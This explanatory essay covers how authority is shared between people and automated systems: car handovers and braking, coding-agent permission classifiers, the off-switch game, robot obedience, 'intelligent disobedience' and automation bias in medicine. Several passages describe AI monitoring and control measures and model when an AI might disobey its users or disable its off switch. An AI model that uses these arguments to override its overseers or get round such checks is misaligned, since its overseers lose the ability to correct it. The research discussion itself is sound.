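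HAVEit, a European research project on automated vehicles, built test cars around this distinction. The driver could move between three levels, from light assistance to high automation, whenever the automation could support them. The automation could usually only propose a change, but it could start a handover to the driver if it was reaching its limits or detected that the driver was drowsy or distracted. It could also take more control if the car needed emergency braking or the driver ignored repeated requests to take over.

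Handovers are risky because the human and the machine can disagree about who is in control. If the driver thinks the car is steering while the car's software has the driver listed as steering, nobody steers. If both try to steer, their inputs conflict, but that is usually easier to fix. HAVEit's cars therefore gave up control only after clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel and force on a pedal. Without those signs, the car brought itself to a safe stop. A prescribing assistant could use the same precaution. Otherwise it might stop renewing a patient's drugs because a doctor had opened the patient's file, while the doctor assumed the renewals were continuing.

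### What AI agents may do without asking

These permissions are most visible today in coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a user's computer. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes two kinds of limit on its agent, Codex. A sandbox fixes where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network, and an approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. In the terms above, the sandbox restricts the agent's ability and the approval policy restricts its authority. When the agent asks, the user can approve that one action or all actions of that type for the rest of the session. The second choice is a use of change authority, though it may not feel like one.

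Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a finer division of authority for its coding agent. In this mode, the agent can read and search files without any check. It can also freely edit files inside the project folder, since the user can review those edits later. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a separate AI model that blocks whatever looks dangerous or goes beyond what the user authorised. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the human.

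Anthropic introduced this mode because users were approving almost every permission prompt. The approval rate was 93% according to that account and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This could just mean that most requests are harmless, but users do push back on some kinds of question, rejecting 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. The same pattern appears in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions. A model that read the transcripts attributed about 70% of the planning decisions to people, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each user prompt set off around ten actions on average.

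Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous requests by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replacing one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Only six testers stopped a command that the classifier would have let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

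The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. These are reasons to doubt the exact figures, but their effect would have to be very large to reverse the result. Anthropic accepts, however, that the mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure. In the earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

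A user who clicks through prompts has the authority to stop each action but little ability to do so at that pace. One response is to intervene less often and at better moments. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on another Anthropic study, in which new users let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%, according to Blockchain News, but users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns, up from 5%. They seem to be moving from in the loop to on the loop. The figures don't show whether their interruptions catch the actions that matter.

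OpenAI has made a similar change to Codex. Users previously chose between approving actions frequently and giving the agent full access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third mode, in which a separate agent reviews actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. Sessions in this mode stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions in the manual approval mode.

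Several parties can widen an agent's permissions:

- Users can write rules that allow certain commands in advance, and about half of active command-line users of Claude Code have done so. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off entirely.
- Administrators can set a default for their organisation or disable the automatic mode.
- The vendor sets the default for everyone else. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic mode standard for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

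Users can switch back with a keystroke, but many will probably keep whatever the vendor chose. The classifier also has a rule against letting the agent modify its own permission settings. Without this rule, an agent allowed to edit files might be able to give itself any other authority. The automatic mode also suspends some permissions users have granted, such as a rule allowing every Python command, because that rule would let an agent do nearly anything.

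More human authority doesn't always produce better work. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents at five levels of human involvement on tasks that ranged from airline bookings to research. With a human as an equal partner, agents completed up to 65.4% of the tasks they had failed alone. Giving the human still more control brought smaller gains and sometimes losses. In one booking task, the agent working alone kept the wrong cabin class and changed the reservation without permission. Equal partnership and a human-led arrangement both fixed these problems, but the human-led one took 50% more turns. The benchmark specifies how its human participants behave, so it can't show how closely real users would pay attention.

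### When a car may brake by itself

A car about to hit something can't wait for an answer the way a coding agent usually can. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) use probability theory to ask when a machine should take over without being asked, which they call a machine-initiated trading of authority. Their first case is a driver who fails to do something the situation requires.

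The vehicle in front brakes hard. The computer first judges whether the situation is unsafe. If so, it checks whether the driver is already braking, and it steps in only if she isn't. It can either sound a warning or apply the brakes. Let $U$ mean that the situation is unsafe and $NA$ that the driver is taking no action. Quotation marks show the computer's judgement, so $P(\text{"U"}\mid U)$ is the probability that it recognises a real danger. $IA$ means that the driver initiates braking after a warning. If the computer's two judgements fail independently, a warning prevents an accident with probability

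$$P(\text{"U"}\mid U)\;P(\text{"NA"}\mid NA)\;P(IA\mid \text{warning})$$

and automatic braking prevents it with probability

$$P(\text{"U"}\mid U)\;P(\text{"NA"}\mid NA)$$

The warning has an extra factor, which can't be greater than 1, so it never prevents more accidents than automatic braking does.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the computer detects danger 95% of the time and the driver's inaction 99% of the time, and that drivers respond to 70% of warnings in time. Warnings then prevent about 66% of the accidents (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.7), while automatic braking prevents about 94% (0.95 × 0.99).

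False alarms make the choice harder. The computer wrongly intervenes in a safe situation $S$ with probability $P(\text{"U"}\mid S)\,P(\text{"NA"}\mid NA)$. Suppose that it mistakes 1% of safe situations for dangerous ones, and that one moment in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million moments when the driver isn't braking, 100 are dangerous and the computer intervenes in about 94 of them. The other 999,900 are safe, and it intervenes in about 9,900. That is about 105 wrong interventions for each right one. For right and wrong interventions to be equally common, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

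Both kinds of support produce the same number of false alarms, but needless braking is worse than a needless warning because it can cause a rear-end collision. In this example, automatic braking prevents about 28 more accidents than warnings do, but it also turns 9,900 needless warnings into needless stops. It is worthwhile only if preventing one accident justifies about 350 needless stops. That might be acceptable if the car brakes lightly on an empty road, but not if it makes emergency stops on a motorway.

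Drivers may also learn over time to ignore warnings if many are needless. If the response rate in the example fell from 70% to 40%, warnings would prevent only about 38% of the accidents. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that the computer could reduce false alarms by collecting more information and deciding as late as possible. This suits automatic braking better than warnings, because a late warning leaves the driver too little time to respond.

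The same arithmetic applies to coding agents, but their mistakes are usually less serious. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in its tests. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (again an invented figure), the classifier would make about five wrong blocks for each right one. After a wrong block, the agent normally has to retry once, so even this ratio could be tolerable.

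### When a car may stop a lane change

In the second case, a driver starts to do something she shouldn't do in that situation, such as moving into a lane where a faster vehicle is approaching from behind. Here the computer checks the driver first, inferring that she intends to change lanes from signs such as more frequent glances at the side mirror. It then judges whether the move is safe.

The car can warn the driver or physically resist the lane change. With *soft protection* the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but she can still turn it by pushing harder. With *hard protection* the car ignores her steering for a while. In the table, $A$ means that the driver is changing lanes and $BO$ means that she breaks off the lane change. The right-hand column uses invented probabilities of 0.9 for detecting her intention, 0.95 for detecting the danger, 0.7 for her giving up after a warning and 0.8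 for her giving up when the wheel stiffens.

| Support | Probability of preventing an accident | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | $P(\text{"A"}\mid A)\,P(\text{"U"}\mid U)\,P(BO\mid \text{warning})$ | about 60% |
| Soft protection | $P(\text{"A"}\mid A)\,P(\text{"U"}\mid U)\,P(BO\mid \text{soft protection})$ | about 68% |
| Hard protection | $P(\text{"A"}\mid A)\,P(\text{"U"}\mid U)$ | about 86% |

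If the lane change is actually safe, all three interfere wrongly with the same probability, $P(\text{"A"}\mid A)\,P(\text{"U"}\mid S)$. A wrong warning is irritating, and wrong soft protection makes her push harder. Wrong hard protection takes the manoeuvre away from her altogether, which could be dangerous if she was swerving around something the sensors had missed. Such mistakes are hard to make rare because engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers and no single threshold suits every driver.

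Protection works better than a warning when the computer wrongly concludes that the driver wants to change lanes. A warning will annoy her, but she won't notice a stiffer wheel because she isn't trying to turn it.

Inagaki and Sheridan also describe driving-simulator experiments in which the computer made no errors. Drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, although it prevented more accidents than warnings did. The proposed explanation, a conjecture based on two manoeuvres, is that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do but resist one that forbids what they want to do. Drivers were reluctant even though the computer was never wrong, and they would have better reasons to object if it gave realistic false alarms.

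A prescribing system could use any of these designs. It might warn about an overdose, require the doctor to type a reason before sending the order (soft protection), or refuse to send it (hard protection). Claude Code's "hard denies", which cover actions such as sending secrets outside the organisation, are closer to soft protection despite the name, because the classifier never approves these actions but the user can run the command herself or leave automatic mode.

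### Must the human have the final say?

A common principle in human factors is that "the human must have final authority over the automation." The law has supported a similar principle in the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

One argument for the principle is that the human usually bears the responsibility, and responsibility without authority is unfair. The human may also know things the machine doesn't, such as why a strange-looking order is right for a particular patient. People also need a way to stop a machine that has gone wrong, as the 737 MAX crews needed.

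Inagaki and Sheridan argue that whether the principle is correct depends on the context. Authority is of little use to a driver who hasn't noticed the danger or has misread it. Even a driver who understands the situation perfectly may have too little time to act. The principle protects nobody if she is then blamed because she formally had full authority. They ask whether a machine that detects she is too late to act should do nothing.

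In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller instead of their collision-avoidance system. The system advised them to climb, while the controller told them to descend. The other aircraft also descended, as its own system advised, and 71 people died. Aviation rules now direct pilots to follow the system over the controller when the two conflict. Pilots still fly the manoeuvre, so they keep control authority but have less discretion.

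Defenders of the principle can reply that final authority means the power to override, not the right to act first. Automatic braking that the driver can cancel would satisfy the principle, and so would soft protection. Inagaki and Sheridan themselves favour letting the machine initiate a takeover while giving the human a way to take authority back. This works well when the human has time to use the override, but if the whole event lasts half a second, the human's final authority is mostly nominal.

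Humans keep final authority in the sense that they design the machine and decide when it may take over. But this doesn't help the person in the car, because the engineer who chose the braking threshold three years ago can't see the road.

The most serious difficulty for the critics is deciding whether the human or the machine is more able at a given moment. Authority should go to whichever can handle the situation, but if the machine decides which that is, it has to assess its own reliability. The 737 MAX system would have assessed its reliability incorrectly, since nothing in its data showed that the sensor was faulty. HAVEit's designers let the driver override the car even in emergencies when no driver could react in time. They knew this gave the driver more authority than ability, and did it to comply with the law.

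The principle seems a good default for decisions that leave time for thought, including most prescriptions. It is much weaker when a person can't respond in time and the machine's judgement has a good record in the same conditions.

### The off-switch game

The car in these examples already has a definition of an accident, but an AI assistant often has to work out what its user wants, as the robot does in the assistance game. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when such a machine has reason to let a human switch it off.

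A robot is considering an action that would be worth $U_a$ to the human, and it doesn't know $U_a$ exactly. It can act at once, bypassing her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and she then either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot's only goal is to maximise value for her. If $\pi^H(U_a)$ is the probability that she allows an action of value $U_a$, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

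$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^H(U_a)\,U_a\right] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\,0\}$$

Suppose an assistant is considering changing a patient's drug. It assigns an 80% chance that the change is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. If the doctor always judges correctly, she allows the good changes and stops the bad ones, so waiting for her is worth 8 and the gain from waiting, $\Delta$, is 4. More generally, a robot has no reason to disable its off switch if the human always chooses correctly by her own preferences. It strictly gains by waiting as long as it assigns some probability to the action being good for her and some to it being bad.

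If the doctor is right only a fraction $q$ of the time, whether the change is good or bad, waiting is worth $12q - 4$, and the assistant gains by waiting only if she is right more than two-thirds of the time. The more confident the assistant is that the change is good, the more reliable the doctor must be for waiting to be better. If the assistant is 99% sure, acting is worth 9.7, and waiting is better only if she is right more than about 98% of the time.

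If a doctor approves every proposal without reading it, the machine does equally well whether it waits for her approval or acts without it, because her approval carries no information. If she rejects a few proposals at random, waiting is worse than acting. This makes reflexive approval by users of coding agents look more worrying, because in this model it removes the machine's reason for asking.

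Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about $U_a$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\dot{\pi}^H\right] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot{\pi}^H$ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her choices track what is good for her. The second is the loss that would follow if her overruling were random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

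The aim is for a machine's uncertainty about what people want to match its evidence, which is difficult to achieve for something as complicated as a person's preferences. A machine that is too confident is hard to correct, while one that is less confident than its evidence warrants is less useful. In the paper's simulations, this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from.

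The game also covers only a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. If there were other sources, the robot might do better by disabling the switch, learning what it needed and then deciding for itself. Its incentive to defer therefore depends on the human providing information it can't easily get elsewhere.

### Obeying an imperfect human

Over many decisions, a machine can learn from the orders it receives. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who repeatedly gives orders to a robot that may disobey them. The human knows her own preferences but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve them. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that estimates her preferences from her past orders and acts on that estimate.

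Always obeying is best if the human never makes mistakes, but if she does, a robot with a correct model of her can do better by sometimes disobeying. After learning from enough orders, it follows only those that are best for her. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually improve on obedience, but the longer it takes to learn, because her orders are less reliable evidence of what is best for her.

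This result depends on the robot having the correct model, and Milli and colleagues also test wrong models in simulations with ten possible actions. In their main tests, the robot's model either omits features that matter to the human or includes irrelevant ones. Suppose a doctor orders a weaker drug because the stronger one made her patient too dizzy to drive. An assistant whose model covers only blood pressure and kidney function can't account for the order and may treat it as a mistake. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

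A model that is too simple is therefore the greater danger, because it makes a reasonable human look irrational. The paper offers a partial check for a robot that estimates the human's preferences by picking those that make the human's orders most probable. Such a robot will follow almost any first order, as long as its model includes preferences that would make the order sensible. So it can obey a first batch of orders regardless of its estimates, and test whether those estimates would have led it to obey anyway. If they often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. With ten trial orders, a robot that used this check did better than one that didn't when the model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't.

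Similarly, a robot that infers the preferences under which the human's orders are most probable takes the same actions even if it misestimates how often she errs. With the theoretically best method, a wrong estimate can change the robot's actions, so a designer who isn't sure how reliable users are might prefer the first method, even though it is cruder.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The simulated humans had fixed preferences and made mistakes in a simple random pattern. Neither is true of real doctors, which probably strengthens the case for caution, since the robot's model of them could be wrong in more ways.

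### Intelligent disobedience

Guide dogs already do something that these models recommend. A trained dog obeys most commands but refuses to step into the road when a car is coming. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* proposes building the same capacity into AI teammates, in five steps. The machine

1. keeps track of standing goals, such as the user's safety,
2. interprets what the user wants at the moment,
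3. infers how she plans to achieve it,
4. checks whether this plan conflicts with either kind of goal, and
5. if it does, settles the conflict by asking, suggesting another plan or, if necessary, overriding her.

A machine that considers the user's plan as well as the command can object earlier and more gently. For example, the next turn may be safe, but the route may lead to a crossing that a guide robot's user can't manage. The robot can propose a different route now that still gets her to her destination. Similarly, an assistant might point out that the drug a doctor has just ordered is safe but will rule out the treatment she has planned for next month. The formal models treat obedience as yes or no, so they leave out asking and suggesting.

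How a machine can disobey depends on how much autonomy it has. With little autonomy, it might correct a spelling mistake without permission. A robot vacuum could refuse to continue when a small animal is in its path. With more autonomy, the machine could take over temporarily, as a guide dog does when it pulls its handler around an obstacle. An autonomous car might break a speed limit if a passenger has a medical emergency. Speeding is much harder to defend than the vacuum's refusal, because the car puts other people at risk and may have misjudged the emergency. Existing overrides are mostly found in navigation, where goals are clear and sensors give quick feedback. In surgery or mental health care, the machine would have much less information to guide it.

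The proposal recommends that research begin with teams whose members fully share the same objectives, and with clear limits on when the machine may act on its own. Human designers would keep ultimate control, including over the thresholds for an override. Fully shared objectives are a large assumption outside settings like guiding a blind person. Because the designers keep control, the machine disobeys its user rather than its developers, and some of the authority the user loses goes to the developers.

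Users may also exploit the capacity to disobey. People already get around the safety rules of language models by presenting harmful requests as fiction. A model allowed to override instructions for good reasons could be tricked by a false reason to override its own safeguards. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* therefore calls for a second layer of protection around the mechanism for disobeying, though it doesn't specify how that layer would work.

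## How human reliance on the machine makes a team fail

A doctor who wants only her patient's recovery and has full authority to overrule her AI assistant can still approve a wrong dose. One common reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. People who supervise machines can also stop monitoring them, lose track of what is going on, forget how to do the job themselves, or ignore correct advice. Fixing one of these failures can make another worse.

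### Six failures

| Failure | What happens | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Error of commission | The human follows wrong advice despite evidence against it | The assistant proposes 20 mg, and the doctor approves although the chart on her desk gives 2 mg |
| Error of omission | The human misses a problem because the machine did not flag it | The assistant gives no warning about a drug interaction, so she doesn't look for one |
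| Complacency | The human monitors less closely than the machine's reliability justifies | After a month without a mistake, she stops opening the orders |
| Loss of situation awareness | The human no longer knows the current state of what she supervises | The assistant has adjusted a patient's drugs for two weeks, and she can't say what he is taking |
| Loss of skill (*deskilling*) | The human gets worse at doing the task herself | She can no longer work out a dose for a patient with failing kidneys |
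| Rejection of good advice | The human ignores or overrules a machine that is right | She dismisses a correct warning because last week's warnings were false |

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. Complacency is a habit that does no harm when the machine makes no mistakes. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and traced both complacency and automation bias to the way people divide their attention. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot else to think about.

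Much of the early evidence came from cockpit tasks. In a simulated flight experiment published in 1999 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid missed events that the aid did not report. They also followed its wrong instructions when valid instruments contradicted them. People without the aid did better at the same monitoring task.

Lost awareness and lost skill are easy to confuse, because either can leave the doctor unable to take over when the assistant fails. One way to tell them apart is to give her fifteen minutes with the patient's record. If she then manages the case well, she only lacked up-to-date information about the patient. If she still can't choose a dose, she has lost the skill and will need practice to get it back.

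### What a review is worth

Suppose the assistant gets 5% of orders wrong, or 50 in every 1,000. A doctor who catches 80% of the errors misses 10, or 1% of all orders. If she comes to trust the assistant and catches only 20%, she misses 40, or 4%. In general, if the assistant's error rate is $e$ and she catches a fraction $c$ of the errors, the share of all orders that are wrong and get through is $e(1-c)$.

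A doctor's check on an AI assistant is useful only to the extent that it is independent. A doctor who misses one error in five will cut a 5% error rate to 1% only if she still misses one in five after seeing the assistant's answer, and trust makes this less likely. Her check can also lose its independence if she and the assistant rely on the same information. If the record gives the wrong body weight, the assistant will compute a wrong dose, and a careful doctor who repeats the calculation from the same record will get the same wrong dose.

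A more accurate assistant can make the team worse if the human catches a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose the vendor cuts the assistant's error rate from 5% to 2%, and the doctor, who now rarely sees a mistake, goes from catching 80% of them to catching 20%. The share of all orders that are wrong and reach patients rises from 1% to 1.6%. If the doctor still caught only 20%, the assistant's error rate would have to fall to 1.25% to bring that share back to 1%.

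She can also spoil good orders. If she wrongly changes a fraction $f$ of the correct ones, the team's total error rate is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

When $e$ is 5% and $c$ is 80%, her review does more harm than good once she spoils more than about 4.2% of the correct orders, which a reviewer who distrusts everything could easily do.

### Wrong advice from language models

In mid-2025, a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how errors in a language model's advice affect doctors' diagnoses. All 44 doctors had 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored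 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors with error-free advice. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The scores cover all six cases, so the effect on the three flawed ones was probably larger than the overall gap. If scores on the other three stayed the same, the average on the flawed cases was about 62%, which is 23 points lower. But the result is hard to interpret because no group worked without AI. Some doctors may have shown automation bias by dropping a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one. Others may have been wrong anyway and missed the help that the comparison group received, which is not automation bias.

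Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, could separate these two groups because they recorded each doctor's answer before showing any advice. Each of the 46 doctors answered 16 dermatology questions. They then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that looks up medical documents and cites them. After judging whether the citations supported CORA's answer, the doctors could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of these the doctor gave up the right answer.

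The citations seem to have mattered a great deal. When doctors thought that a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with only 2 of 25 when they thought that no citation did. These numbers are small, and nobody assigned the citations at random, so doctors who were already half persuaded may have been more inclined to see a citation as supportive. It was still reasonable for doctors to be swayed by citations, because in questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

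### Rejecting good advice

Doctors in the same experiment more often made the opposite mistake of not taking correct advice. In 171 cases the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right, and in 61 of these the doctor did not adopt CORA's answer. Doctors gave up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 cases. CORA was right far more often than it was wrong, so doctors had more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. A hospital that only tried to make its doctors more sceptical could therefore lose more correct answers than it saved.

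Researchers often call relying too little on the machine *disuse* or underreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists overconfidence in one's own ability, past machine errors and discomfort with automation among its possible causes. A related term, *algorithm aversion*, describes people ignoring accurate recommendations or avoiding the system altogether, often after seeing it make a mistake.

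In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI tool's mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than its mistakes on hard ones. One might expect this, since a tool that fails at something simple looks broken. The 577 participants, all American adults, watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success paid 50 cents.

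More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the failed tasks made no significant difference (23 cents after errors on easy tasks, 25 after errors on hard ones). The response to the number of errors also looks weak, because bids fell by only 6 cents between one error and five. For someone confident of writing a good prompt, the tool's value would fall by 20 cents, from 45 if it works nine times in ten to 25 if it works half the time. But ten examples are few, and participants may have doubted their own prompts. They were also deciding whether to use the tool, not checking its work, so the experiment can't show whether errors make people more watchful.

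### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial plant can make its operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to program and leave the rest to the operator, who in practice has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time just watching may perform like a beginner. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but an emergency leaves no time for such preparation. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so she needs more skill than normal operation requires.

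Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that the operator has to judge whether the computer's decisions are correct, even though it was installed because it makes better decisions than she does.

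Automation makes the hard parts of the job harder by taking away the easy parts. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. She knew of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual on night shifts unless managers were there to stop them.

Bainbridge's claim about attention has good support from the old vigilance experiments and from Anthropic's test, in which people stopped planted dangerous commands less often the longer a session went on. Her claim that people can't check a machine that decides better than they do is too strong for many AI tasks, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease can still order the test for it. Her worry is more convincing where checking is difficult, and *Cognitive reshaping and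 resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more as advice becomes harder to corroborate.

The idea that machines take the easy parts of a job fits AI less well than it fitted chemical plants. Language models handle some tasks that people find hard and fail at some that people find easy, so the supervisor may not know in advance which cases need her. This probably makes monitoring harder than Bainbridge supposed. Whether people's skills fade is a separate question, which researchers have recently begun to study in hospitals by measuring skill loss.

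### Do doctors lose their skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The tool was on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared only procedures done without it, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

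The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But the rate of advanced adenomas hardly changed, going from 0.062 to 0.063 per procedure.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, offers other explanations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. He notes that the total number of procedures, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without a new tool. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits.

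A Norwegian trial supports the idea of changed habits, though not conclusively. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

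| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may disappear once the tool is gone. A doctor who expects the screen to mark polyps may search less thoroughly when it doesn't. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors moved their eyes less over the image when they had AI support.

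But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the tool than without it. They may have paid little attention to it, in which case they would not have lost skill by relying on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning. The average time since their first procedure in the study rose from about 7 months in the first phase to 24 in the last, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline.

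The evidence for Bainbridge's claim that skill fades is weak in this field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured skill retention directly, the Polish one. A short-term change in how doctors search seems more likely than a lasting loss of skill, but it would harm patients just as much while it continued.

Ibrahim and colleagues compare narrow deskilling, such as slower mental arithmetic among people with calculators, with a broad decline in reasoning, writing and judgement. Calculators are reliable, so being slower at arithmetic rarely matters. But language models still make mistakes in the areas where people might stop practising, and someone who can no longer reason through a case can't supervise a machine doing it.

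### What reduces overreliance

Deciding before seeing the advice is the remedy with the clearest recent support. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers in China 12 classroom scenarios with AI recommendations, half of them good and half containing a planted error. One group recorded its own judgement first, and another saw the recommendation first. When the advice was misleading, the group that decided first chose the experts' preferred answer 53.5% of the time, against 37.3% for the other group. When the advice was good, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even when the advice was misleading, the teachers who decided first did about as well as a third group that worked without AI.

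Real assistants are wrong less than half of the time. If Yan's raw differences held for an assistant that errs in 5% of cases, deciding first would gain about 0.8 points from the bad advice (5% of 16.2) and lose about 0.95 from the good advice (95% of 1.0). The true loss could be zero or several times larger, so it isn't clear that deciding first improves average accuracy with a reliable assistant. It makes most sense where the assistant is often wrong, or where following bad advice does much more harm than missing good advice.

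Answering first does not give full protection either. Chanda and colleagues also made doctors answer first, and the doctors still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians use AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

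Explaining an AI's answer doesn't reliably help people catch its mistakes. *From model failure to system harm* describes a study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. *AI Consilium* cites another study in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnosis they saw, even though the explanations contained serious errors. This is less surprising if a check has to be independent to work, because an explanation comes from the same system as the answer and can make a wrong answer more persuasive without testing it. A citation is better in principle, because the doctor can read the source herself, but she still has to notice when the source doesn't support the claim.

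Showing uncertainty could help the doctor focus on the orders most likely to be wrong. Suppose the assistant marks 100 of its 1,000 orders as uncertain, including 40 of its 50 errors. If she catches 90% of the errors among the marked orders and 20% among the rest, she misses 12. If the marks were random, they would cover only about 5 errors, and she would miss roughly 36. How much the display helps therefore depends on how well the assistant's stated confidence matches its actual mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues report that such displays affect how much people rely on a system, but that current language models can't express their uncertainty reliably.

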